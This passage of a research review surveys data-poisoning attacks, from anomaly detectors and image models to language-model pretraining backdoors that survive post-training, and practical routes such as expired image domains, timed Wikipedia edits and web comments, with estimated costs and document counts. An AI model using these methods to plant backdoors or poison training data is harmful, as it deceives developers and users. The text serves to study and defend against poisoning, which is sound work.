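Part of the collapse may come from how Ozbek and colleagues split the data. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, they assigned records to training and test sets at random, so consecutive records from one attack could end up in both. An attack record in the test set might then have near-copies in the contaminated training data, which would hurt neighbor-based detectors most. On a running system, this corresponds to an attacker who repeats an attack already in the detector's training data. An attacker who tried a new attack would probably gain less from the contamination.

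The random noise had little effect, but it was very weak, with a typical size of 15% of each measurement's standard deviation. Ozbek and colleagues caution against concluding that the detectors would tolerate other kinds of tampering with sensor data.

### Misplaced data and crafted points

PCA's F1 score fell by at most 0.045 on the water-treatment data, yet Rubinstein and colleagues nearly ruined a PCA detector by raising traffic on a few links by 20%. The two studies differ in data, task and how they set the threshold, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The most likely reason for the contrast is that the chaff exploited variance, the quantity PCA learns from, while the attacks in the water-treatment data weren't designed to increase variance in a useful direction. A detector that tolerates attack data included in its training set by mistake may therefore still be easy to poison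 on purpose.

Choosing the contamination carefully helps an attacker only if the selection criterion is right. Ozbek and colleagues expected attack records near the average normal record to be stealthy, but in small amounts these often did less harm than random ones. A record can be close to the overall average without being near the attacks that the attacker wants to hide. They describe their targeted method as a simple heuristic and say the result does not mean that random contamination does more harm than an optimized attack.

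Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) studied optimized attacks on autoencoders that monitor industrial plants in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*. The attacker controls one or more sensors and can report false readings, for instance that a full water tank is nearly empty, so that the plant overfills it. Normally, the autoencoder would reconstruct such a reading poorly and raise an alarm. The attacker therefore feeds it gradually changing false readings during operation, and periodic retraining teaches it to reconstruct the reading that the attacker needs.

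The operator retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so every false reading has to stay below the alarm threshold. The retrained detector must also not raise false alarms on honest data, because these could give the attack away. Kravchik and colleagues developed two methods for creating the false readings. One constructs readings between the normal ones and those of the planned attack. The other works backward through the detector's training to calculate how a small change in each false reading would alter the trained network's error on the planned attack. Both methods worked in their tests, which assumed that the attacker knew the detector's design and training settings. They justify this assumption by arguing that state-sponsored groups often attack industrial plants. Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) object that this kind of poisoning also requires precise knowledge of the readings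 that the attack will produce, and they propose backdoors for the same type of detector.

### A short chain of points

Clustering is the clearest example of why ε can mislead. Bhargava's 2019 thesis, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, set out to estimate the minimum number of poisoned examples an attacker needs against three detectors, one of which uses the clustering algorithm DBSCAN. The attacks leave the harmful example unchanged. A thief who wants to make one large purchase with a stolen credit card, for example, has no use for a smaller one that passes the fraud check. The thief can instead add fake, ordinary-looking data until the large purchase seems normal.

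DBSCAN groups examples in crowded regions. An example with enough others within a set distance is a core point, and a cluster spreads from one core point to the next. Examples that no cluster reaches count as anomalies.

Suppose the login page uses DBSCAN, and a name becomes a core point if at least five names, including itself, are within one character of its length. Honest names fill the range from 4 to 12 characters, and the attacker wants a 32-character name to pass. The attacker sends two names of each length from 13 to 31, 38 in total. Each has enough neighbors to be a core point, so the cluster extends past 12 characters to 31, and the 32-character name joins it.

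Kloft and Laskov's detector, with a window of 1,000 points, would need 5,000 hostile names to accept the same request. The DBSCAN attack needs 38 whether the log holds a thousand honest names or a million, so ε is 3.7% in the first case and 0.004% in the second. Requiring 50 names instead of five would raise the number of hostile names needed only to about 340. Every honest point dilutes the attacker's influence on an average, but honest points elsewhere don't break a chain. With many measurements, however, building the chain may be difficult, because each link would have to be a request that someone can actually send.

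A chain of poisoned samples can also merge two clusters that should be separate. An attacker can write programs whose recorded behavior lies between two malware families until Malheur, a malware-clustering tool, puts both families in one cluster. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* reported that even a very small percentage of poisoned samples could seriously compromise Malheur's results.

### Would labels have helped?

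Nkashama et al. and Ozbek et al. tested only detectors that learn from data presumed normal. Few experiments seem to subject supervised and unsupervised detectors to the same contamination, so the evidence that missing labels cause the vulnerability to poisoning is incomplete.

The water-treatment data gives a rough idea of what such a comparison might show. Its training portion contains about 38,000 attack records, and contamination of 1% would put about 2,800 of them among the normal records. A supervised classifier trained on the same portion would still have about 35,000 correctly labeled attack records, or 13 for each mislabeled one. If it classified each record by a vote among the nearest neighbors, the vote would usually be right. At 10%, about 27,700 attack records would be mislabeled and only 10,600 labeled correctly, so the vote would often be wrong. By this estimate, labels would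 protect against the small amounts of contamination that ruined the neighbor-based detectors, but only if somebody had already labeled thousands of attacks of the same kind.

Both studies made limited use of labels. Ozbek and colleagues reset every detector's alarm threshold after contamination, using clean, labeled validation data. Nkashama and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score, using labels from part of the test set. The detectors still failed, because a threshold only divides a ranking of examples into two parts. If training has given attacks the same scores as honest records, no threshold can separate them.

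Few operators have labels like these, so real losses may be larger than the measured ones. But an operator who did have them would at least know something was wrong when the detector's score on known attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.34. Barreno and colleagues proposed this kind of check in 2006. It would miss a poisoned detector that fails only on an attack absent from the reference set. For example, if the set contained no bots, the check would miss the autoencoder that learned to ignore them.

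### Cleaning the data first

One defense against these attacks is to remove suspicious examples before or during training. DUAD, one of the detectors that Nkashama and colleagues tested, does this. It groups the training data, trains an autoencoder on the groups whose members closely resemble one another, and periodically regroups the data during training. The assumption is that attacks are more scattered than honest examples.

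On one dataset, DUAD's F1 score barely changed, from 0.917 with clean data to 0.915 at 12% contamination, while a plain autoencoder's fell from 0.941 to 0.811. On the most recent dataset, DUAD's score fell from 0.675 to 0.437, hardly better than the autoencoder's 0.420. Nkashama and colleagues attribute this to attack records that closely resemble normal traffic. DUAD is also slow on large datasets because it repeatedly regroups all the data.

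Alternatively, the operator can divide a month's log into 30 days, train a small detector on each day, and discard any example that most of the 30 detectors flag. If an attack lasted two days, 28 detectors were trained without it and will outvote the other two. This recovers a nearly clean training set without labels, as long as attacks are brief or rare. An attacker who sends a few hostile requests every day contaminates all 30 detectors, which will then classify the requests as normal. Rubinstein and colleagues' slow attack lasted for weeks. The vote would also remove legitimate events that happen once a month, such as a payroll run, so a detector trained on the remaining data would raise an alarm at the next one.

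Many robust detectors also need an estimate of the contamination ratio ε, which operators rarely know. *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* found that wrong estimates did not harm such detectors on six benchmark datasets. This is reassuring about ordinary contamination, but an attacker who knew the cleaning rule could design examples to pass it.

Bhargava tried to detect poisoning from the drift it causes. This worked but made the anomaly detector perform worse, as one would expect if legitimate changes in the data sometimes resemble those caused by poisoning.

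### Recorded data and running systems

These experiments mostly use recorded data, which doesn't change in response to an attack. In a working plant, a false reading that a tank is nearly empty makes the control system pump in more water. Other sensors then register the change, which may make the false reading easier to detect or spoil the attacker's plan. Kravchik and colleagues also tested an attack on a simulated chemical plant whose controls reacted to the false readings, and they report that poisoning a system under active control poses additional challenges. Benchmarks built from recorded data may therefore overstate how easily an attacker can poison a detector in a working plant.

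Benchmarks can also understate the danger. Ozbek and colleagues kept the validation data clean to isolate the effect of contaminated training data, but they acknowledge that in practice the same errors could reach both. The operator would then choose a threshold that suits the poisoned detector, and the check against known attacks would not reveal the damage. Both benchmark studies also drew their contamination from attacks staged by the dataset's creators, while an attacker can choose an attack to suit the detector.

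It is also unclear how much contamination is realistic. Experimenters set ε at 1% or 10% for convenience, but on a live system it depends on the volume of honest traffic, how long the attacker can keep going and how many hostile examples the operator removes. Honest behavior is less stable on a live system than in most benchmarks. The Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that the PCA detector was unreliable before anyone attacked it. An operator used to frequent false alarms may not notice a few more caused by poisoning.

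## Laboratory attacks on models pretrained on unlabeled data

Poisoning an anomaly detector can only change what it accepts, but a self-supervised model learns which outputs go with which inputs, and an attacker who supplies a document supplies both. Researchers tested such attacks on image models around 2021 and on language models a few years later. In several of these experiments, the attacker's share of the training data, ε, was thousands of times smaller than in those on detectors.

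### The writer supplies the answer

During pretraining, a language model gives the actual next token a probability p, and the training program assigns a penalty of −log p, which is zero at p = 1 and grows as p falls. Training lowers the average penalty over the whole collection.

Suppose 40 pages in the collection contain the words "the bridge opened in", and 30 of them continue with 1931 and ten with 1951. The total penalty is lowest when the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.75 and 1951 a probability of 0.25, which are the proportions among those 40 pages. Pages that never mention the bridge don't enter the calculation. If an attacker wrote the ten pages with 1951 and the collection holds a billion pages, ε is 0.000001%, but the attacker wrote a quarter of the pages that determine this answer. (A real model keeps no separate tally for each phrase. It generalizes from similar passages,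 so text about other bridges has some influence too.)

Self-supervised models learn from an enormous number of labels, nearly all written by strangers. Like the attacker in Kearns and Li's analysis, these strangers control both an example's content and its label.

### A few labels and many guesses

Semi-supervised learning falls between supervised and self-supervised learning because it trains on a small set of labeled examples and a large set of unlabeled ones. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, attacked image classifiers trained this way by adding pictures only to the unlabeled set. The classifier learns from the labeled pictures, then predicts labels for the unlabeled ones. When its confidence in a prediction is high enough, the training program trains on that prediction as if it were a real label.

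Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to mistake a particular picture of a dog for a bird. The attacker can't label the picture "bird", so they add a series of unlabeled blends that starts with a labeled picture of a bird and ends with the dog. The classifier learns to label the bird correctly, extends that label to the most similar blend, and continues along the series. This resembles the chain of points that stretches a DBSCAN cluster, except that here a label spreads along the chain. Carlini recorded the classifier's guesses throughout one training run, and the wrong label spread from blend to blend until it reached the target picture at about the 80th pass through the data.

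One test used 50,000 small photographs, only 40 of them labeled. Adding poisoned pictures equal to 0.1% of the unlabeled data, about 50 pictures, made FixMatch, a leading method, give the target the attacker's chosen label in seven of eight trials. Across three methods and three datasets, the attack succeeded 67% of the time at 0.1% and 91% at 0.5%. Carlini cites attacks on fully labeled datasets that needed to poison about 1% of the data when the attacker could add only correctly labeled pictures.

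Each setting had only eight trials. In a test of 1,600 combinations of starting picture and target, with training shortened to save time, 51% of attacks succeeded, ranging from about 25% to 85% depending on the label the attacker wanted. The main attack also assumes that the attacker knows at least one labeled picture. Without that knowledge, about half the attacks succeeded even when the attacker's share was 1%.

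Adding trusted labels weakened the attack on some methods. On the same photographs, raising the number of labels from 40 to 4,000 cut the attack's successes from five of eight trials to one for a method called MixMatch, and from five to two for another called UDA. FixMatch stayed at seven of eight. Carlini also found that more accurate methods were easier to poison, while the attack rarely worked on older ones that reached only about 60% accuracy. He suggests that better methods extract more meaning from unlabeled data, including the poison. If he is right, better training methods won't remove the problem.

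### Captions from the web

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) studied models that train on pictures and their captions from the web, as OpenAI's CLIP does. Contrastive learning trains a model to convert each picture and caption into a list of numbers, so that a picture's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The model can then classify a photograph by checking whether its numbers are closer to those for "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog". The captions serve as labels during training, and whoever posted a picture wrote its caption.

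Carlini and Terzis's main dataset had 3 million captioned pictures. One attack tried to make the model put a single chosen picture into a chosen one of 1,000 categories. With three poisoned picture-caption pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, 40% of the models did so. In a dataset of 15 million pictures, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis also planted a backdoor, meant to make the model put any picture containing a trigger into the attacker's category. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, this worked about half the time. They report that earlier backdoor attacks on supervised models had needed to poison about 1% of the data.

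The hundredfold difference seems to reflect mainly the protection that a separate labeler provides, and less the learning algorithms themselves. The 1% figure comes from attacks in which every poisoned example has a correct label, while someone writing a caption can write anything. An attacker who could also put false labels in a supervised system's training data would need far fewer examples, although, as Carlini points out, such examples are easy to detect.

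Contrastive models are harder to poison in one respect. A supervised model trained on a false label can reduce its penalty only by learning that label. A contrastive model trained on a false caption can move either the picture's representation toward the caption's or the caption's toward the picture's, and only the first helps this attacker. Carlini and Terzis found that they could push training toward the first outcome by varying the captions.

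The lack of labels can also make poisoning harder to detect. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) explains that an attacker who cannot use a label to tie the poison to a category must make the poisoned examples resemble real members of that category. The model then learns the backdoor and the intended task from the same examples, and its error on poisoned data falls about as fast as its error on clean data. A defense that looks for examples a model learns unusually quickly would therefore have little evidence to use. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews similar attacks beyond captioned pictures, including attacks on models of networks and on models that many participants train jointly.

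### Poisoned text that outlasts post-training

Chatbot users interact with a model that has been through post-training, so a backdoor from pretraining matters to them only if it survives that stage. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by training language models from scratch, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the data used for the open model family they imitated, and the attacker controlled 0.1% of those tokens. The models then went through clean post-training in two steps, one on example conversations and one on pairs of better and worse answers.

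Zhang and colleagues tried to teach four behaviors, each in separate models:

- Producing gibberish when the trigger is present. The larger part of this effect survived, and some post-trained models did it for up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, their output was indistinguishable from a clean model's.
- Revealing the text of the prompt, which may be private, when the trigger is present. This survived too. Above 1 billion parameters, poisoned models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack, and larger models leaked more than smaller ones.
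- Complying with harmful requests when the trigger is present. This did not measurably survive.
- Preferring one product to another, or one false statement to a true one, with no trigger at all. This survived as a consistent bias on questions that the poison did not contain.

Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent, or having "survived", if it has a measurable effect after post-training compared with an unpoisoned model, which is a low bar. To test for the bias, they checked whether the model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the alternative. This does not measure how often a user would see that answer.

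The harmful-request attack may have failed because post-training includes many examples of how to respond to harmful requests, which work directly against the attack, whereas it probably contains nothing about responding to an unknown trigger with nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that their models may not have been capable enough to learn the behavior, since they often produced broken text when the trigger was present. They contrast their result with an experiment in which backdoors survived safety training. But in that experiment, Hubinger and colleagues implanted the backdoor after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious data, which an outsider could seldom do. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned pretraining data can also affect how models act as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, even after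 clean post-training.

To find the smallest effective share of poison, Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack at 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. The attack clearly persisted down to 0.001%, or one token in 100,000. But every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment could not show whether success depended on the poison's share or its amount. If it depends on the share, an attacker needs ten times as much poison for a dataset ten times as large, which soon becomes impractical, but if it depends on the amount, a larger dataset gives no protection.

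### About 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training data by giving larger models more clean data, as developers usually do. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest on half and on double that amount. They trained each configuration with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models.

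The attack again aimed to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger. The measure was perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the probability that a language model gives a typical token, so nonsense scores high. A rise of 50 after the trigger means noticeably degraded text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data is tiny and shrinks as the models grow:

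| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

From the top row to the bottom, the poisoned share falls by a factor of about 22, while the attack's success stays roughly the same. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this fairly well when converted to token counts. The lowest share that clearly worked in their study, 0.001%, was a million tokens, and the 0.0001% that did not clearly work was 100,000. In the later study, 420,000 tokens worked and about 168,000 did not. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the documents differed and only the earlier study measured the effect after post-training.

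Souly and colleagues also continued the pretraining of a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, adding poison that taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In a separate experiment on fine-tuning, a form of post-training, they taught two chat models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. When they taught one of these models, GPT-3.5-turbo, to switch languages instead, exceeding 80% success took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size.

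Souly and colleagues searched for simple formulas to summarize the fine-tuning results. In the formulas that fit, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By these formulas, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about three poisoned examples for one model and five for the other. Souly and colleagues warn against extrapolating from the formulas, because slightly different data could produce a different one.

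The figure of 250 documents applies only to one simple behavior, producing gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters before any post-training. This may be among the easiest behaviors to teach, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior takes more documents.

They also leave open whether such a backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and their evidence suggests it can be fragile. In what they call simulated alignment, they used answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behavior and trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 examples brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The examples did not include the trigger, so a developer would not need to know it. But the training targeted the backdoor's behavior directly,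 as safety training does for harmful requests. A backdoor that produces something developers never thought to train against might last longer, as the gibberish backdoor did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Despite these limits, the experiments are evidence against the claim that retraining on live data causes the exposure. The models trained on each dataset once, with the poison scattered at random, and the attacker got no feedback and no chance to adjust. Live retraining may make an attack easier, but an attack can succeed without it.

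### When the aim is to lower quality

Indiscriminate poisoning of pretraining data behaves differently from a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether a share ε of the training tokens was corrupted. They then compared the models' perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ followed an approximate power law:

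Δ ≈ C · ε^a

The exponent a was not a whole number, and both C and a changed during training and with model size. The shares were larger than in backdoor research because the aim was to measure a general loss of quality.

A fractional exponent needs an explanation, because the simplest theory predicts a = 2. A fully trained clean model sits at the lowest point of its error curve, which is shaped like a parabola there. A small amount of poison shifts the model by a distance proportional to ε, so the error rises in proportion to ε². Under that law, an attacker who used a hundredth of the poison would do only a ten-thousandth of the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that any smooth training problem of this kind gives whole-number powers, so a fractional exponent requires a less regular problem.

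They find a candidate in data where rare examples carry much of the useful information. Their theoretical model has many separate features, and each example concerns one of them. The learner caps how much any example can count, which reduces the poison's effect but also discards some of the information in the rare honest examples. They choose the cap that best balances these two effects, then calculate how the damage grows with ε.

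How much the damage falls when the poisoned fraction ε shrinks depends on how much clean data each feature has. If every feature has many clean examples, they dilute the poison everywhere. If each has only a few, one poisoned example can dominate its feature, and ε determines how many features the poison reaches rather than how badly it harms each one. For one typical setting of the data, damage is proportional to ε when clean examples are plentiful and to √ε when they are scarce, so cutting ε to a hundredth cuts the damage to a hundredth in the first case but only to a tenth in the second.

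Halder and colleagues confirmed these exponents in simulations of their theoretical model. Applying them to real language models requires further assumptions about how training behaves, and they say that very small shares of poison need more experiments. Their results therefore don't predict what 0.00016% of poison would do to a model's general quality. But the distinction between plentiful and scarce clean examples also helps explain how a backdoor can work at that share.

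### Why a fixed number can be enough

Under Kloft and Laskov's limit of ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the attacker's share of the training data, an attacker with a share of 0.00016% could move their detector's center by only 0.0000016 radii on average. The nearest exploit in their tests needed a shift about 36,000 times as large. Yet 250 documents, the same share of the training data, changed the behavior of a language model with 13 billion parameters.

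A likely explanation is that clean data counteracts the two attacks to different degrees. An average depends on every example, so each clean point pulls the center back. A backdoor depends on what follows the trigger, and if honest writers never use the trigger, their text has no examples of what should follow it. The attacker in the bridge example wrote a quarter of the relevant pages, but an attacker whose trigger nobody else uses writes all of them, however many other pages the collection holds. The nearest-neighbor detector that five attack records could mislead had a similar weakness.

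But clean text is not completely irrelevant, because a model stores everything in the same parameters and training on other things can disturb a backdoor. A simple calculation can include both effects. Let w be the strength of the learned link between the trigger and the behavior. Suppose each poisoned document adds an amount g to w, and each clean document removes a small fraction λ of it. If m poisoned documents are spread evenly over a training run of T documents, the strength at the end is about

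w = m · g · (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is much smaller than 1, clean training erases almost nothing, so w is close to m · g and only the number of poisoned documents matters. When λT is much larger than 1, w is close to (g/λ) · (m/T), which is the poisoned share multiplied by a constant. The same rule can therefore make an attack depend on the count or on the share, according to how quickly clean training erases the poison's effect. Kloft and Laskov's detector erases it quickly because an honest point has the same weight as a hostile one.

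Suppose λ is one billionth. In a run of 260 million documents, λT is 0.26, and 250 poisoned documents keep the strength of about 220. In a run of 10 billion, they keep the strength of only 25, so the attacker would need about ten times as many for the same effect. Under this rule, a fixed count should work over a certain range of dataset sizes and then stop working. Nobody has measured g or λ in these experiments, so the calculation illustrates the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

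Some evidence is consistent with the idea that clean data slowly erases a backdoor. In an early test, Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pictures constant while changing the size of the dataset. With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was equally strong at every size from 50,000 to 3 million. With 75, it stayed strong up to 1 million pictures but weakened at 2 and 3 million, perhaps because 75 were barely enough to create it.

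Souly and colleagues measured erasure more directly by planting the language-switching backdoor and then continuing pretraining on clean data only. The backdoor faded slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training. Because erasure slowed as training continued, a constant λ probably overstates long-term erasure. The poisoned model had also begun to react to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but clean training quickly corrected this. The difference in speed may arise because ordinary text contains more that resembles those phrases than resembles the trigger itself, though the experiment did not test this.

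In fine-tuning, enough clean data erased the backdoor. When all the poison came at the beginning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Poison spread throughout the data worked much better, as the formula would suggest, because new poisoned examples kept restoring the link. Twenty poisoned examples were enough at the beginning but not at the end, which the formula does not predict and for which Souly and colleagues have no good explanation. They also found that the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples it processes before each adjustment. They suspect that the number of adjustments matters as well as the number of examples.

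A rival explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could cancel out the dilution from their larger datasets. Carlini and Terzis found that larger image models were easier to poison, and Souly and colleagues think that size may contribute. But model size cannot fully explain the result, because the number of poisoned examples needed also stayed nearly constant when only the data grew. For pretraining from scratch, that comparison covers only a fourfold range of data, on the two smallest models. The hundredfold range comes from fine-tuning, where the clean data is much less varied than web text.

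A more decisive test would be to add honest documents that contain the trigger and measure how much more poison the attacker then needs. If the explanation is right, the amount should rise with the number of such documents. A trigger that occurs naturally, like the hats that Khaddaj and colleagues put on cats, should therefore require more poison than one that nobody else uses.

The same prediction applies to the attack that biased a model toward a product or a false statement. This attack uses no trigger, and honest writers may have written a lot about the subject, so the attacker's share of the text about that subject should matter. An attacker might need far more than 250 documents to change a model's answers about a famous river, and perhaps far fewer for a product that hardly anyone has reviewed. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack only at 0.1% of the pretraining data, which was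 100 million tokens for their models, and did not vary the amount of honest text about each subject.

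## Measurements of how attacker-written text reaches web training sets

In the laboratory attacks on pretraining, the experimenters put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider has to publish it somewhere, and it then has to survive several stages of automatic processing. Researchers have measured how often it would survive and how much some routes would cost.

### From web page to training set

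Until a crawler (a program that downloads web pages) fetches a post on a travel blog, the blog's owner can change the page, strangers can add comments to it, and anyone can take it over by buying the domain if the owner stops paying for it. The only check at this point is whatever moderation the owner does.

Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive whose operators have scanned the web regularly since 2008. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counts 194.9 billion captured pages in it. According to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), the operators use the previous crawl's records to list the pages to fetch each month, and they rank sites by harmonic centrality, which is high for sites that other sites can reach through few links. Centrality is a weak guide to quality. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), choosing sites by centrality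 did worse than choosing at random when one common quality classifier judged the pages. Centrality is probably no better a guide to honesty, because old links still point to a domain after its registration lapses, and anyone who then buys the domain inherits them.

Once the crawler has stored the page, outsiders can no longer change that copy. A text extractor then keeps the main text and discards menus and other clutter. Simple rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and a language filter removes pages in unwanted languages. A classifier scores the rest for quality. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a pipeline called Dolma 3 that sorts pages into 24 topics and ranks the pages within each topic by quality score. Pipelines also remove duplicates. The first version of Dolma, described in *Dolma* (2024), removed duplicate pages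 before filtering and duplicate paragraphs at the end. None of these steps checks who wrote the text or whether it is true.

### Pictures behind expired links

Unlike most text datasets, image datasets often contain only links and captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the pictures themselves. Each user downloads the pictures separately, so although the captions are fixed, whoever owns a linked domain can change the pictures that later users receive at any time.

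Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how many of these links an attacker could take over. They looked up every domain in ten datasets, from two locations, in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as buyable if it had expired and a registrar offered it for sale. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each dataset. (A table in the revised paper, which refers to 2023, gives shares from 0.01% to 0.61%.) Control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures, would have cost no more than $60 a year. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

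This matters only if people still download the pictures. To find out, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's links on those domains, and at least half of that address's requests were for that dataset. By this measure, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The researchers' server returned only an error message, so nobody received altered pictures.

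The attacker can't write the captions but can choose domains whose pictures already have suitable ones, which weakens any protection from having someone else write them. To make a model mistake a picture for an apple, they can buy domains whose pictures have captions mentioning apples and serve their own pictures there. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on a local copy of LAION-400M, using only domains that together cost up to $1,000. With 1,000 pictures replaced, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model put the chosen picture in the attacker's category 60% of the time. In another test, the attack made a safety filter treat a harmless picture as explicit more than 90% of the time.

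They also searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In one they found only a domain reseller showing advertisements, and in the other they found no matches.

Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. A downloader can then discard any picture whose code does not match the published one. Six of the ten datasets now publish hashes: LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B, CC3M and CC12M. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. However, two older datasets of faces had published hashes for years, and most of the programs people used to download them ignored the hashes. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper published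 no hashes.

Hash checks also reject pictures that changed for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Websites had resized, compressed or replaced the rest. A user who required exact matches would lose more than 60% of the available pictures to exclude an attacker who might control 0.1% of them. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more pictures, but attackers can alter a picture without changing such a hash.

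Most text datasets avoid this attack because their maintainers distribute the text itself, so every user gets the same copy. A hash of that copy would let users check that nobody had changed it since the crawl, but not whether the page already contained attacker-written text when it was crawled.

### Wikipedia edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, often within minutes. But people train models on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when the snapshot was taken, even if an editor restores the article a minute later.

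At the time of the study, Wikipedia made its English snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady rate. Carlini and colleagues used the edit history to work out how long the previous snapshot had taken to reach each article, then added that delay to the next snapshot's start time to predict when it would reach the same article. Their predictions were usually within about 30 minutes of the actual time.

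They then estimated how many malicious edits would get into a snapshot. An edit fails if it arrives after the snapshot program has passed the article, or if an editor undoes it before the program gets there. In 18 months of edit history, about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. They counted an edit as a failure whenever it might have come too late. Otherwise, they used the probability that it would still be in place at the latest time the snapshot could have been taken. By this count, 6.5% of edits would succeed with the best timing.

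For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, so the timing of their snapshots is easier to predict. Poisoning them also matters more, since models for those languages often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

Nobody could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia in practice, because the site limits editing rates and bans vandals. In the laboratory, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. An attacker would need about 3,850 edits to poison that many articles at a 6.5% success rate. A program with many accounts could make that many edits, though thousands of similar edits within a day would probably attract attention. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, so they could not test how the site's defenses would respond.

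They suggested that Wikipedia either copy its articles in random order or hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. They estimated that extending the window from five minutes to one day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the revised paper reports no change in how the foundation makes snapshots.

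### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a small part of a modern training set, only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Most of the rest comes from ordinary websites, many of which let strangers write on their pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment on such a site would end up in a training set. The study assumes an attacker who doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit, but can post comments automatically and run any filtering software that developers have made public.

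Their method, called HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 edition of Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments in stored copies of those pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words and ran the text extractor that Dolma 3 uses. The inserted text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases.

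The third factor is the share of pages that pass Dolma 3's filters. The simple rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, or about 5.5% overall. Removing duplicate pages made no difference. The product of the three factors is about 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

At 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages. Nearly all of those pages have no comment section, so a program could skip them. The attacker would then have to post about 6,300 comments, which is 250/(0.719 × 0.055).

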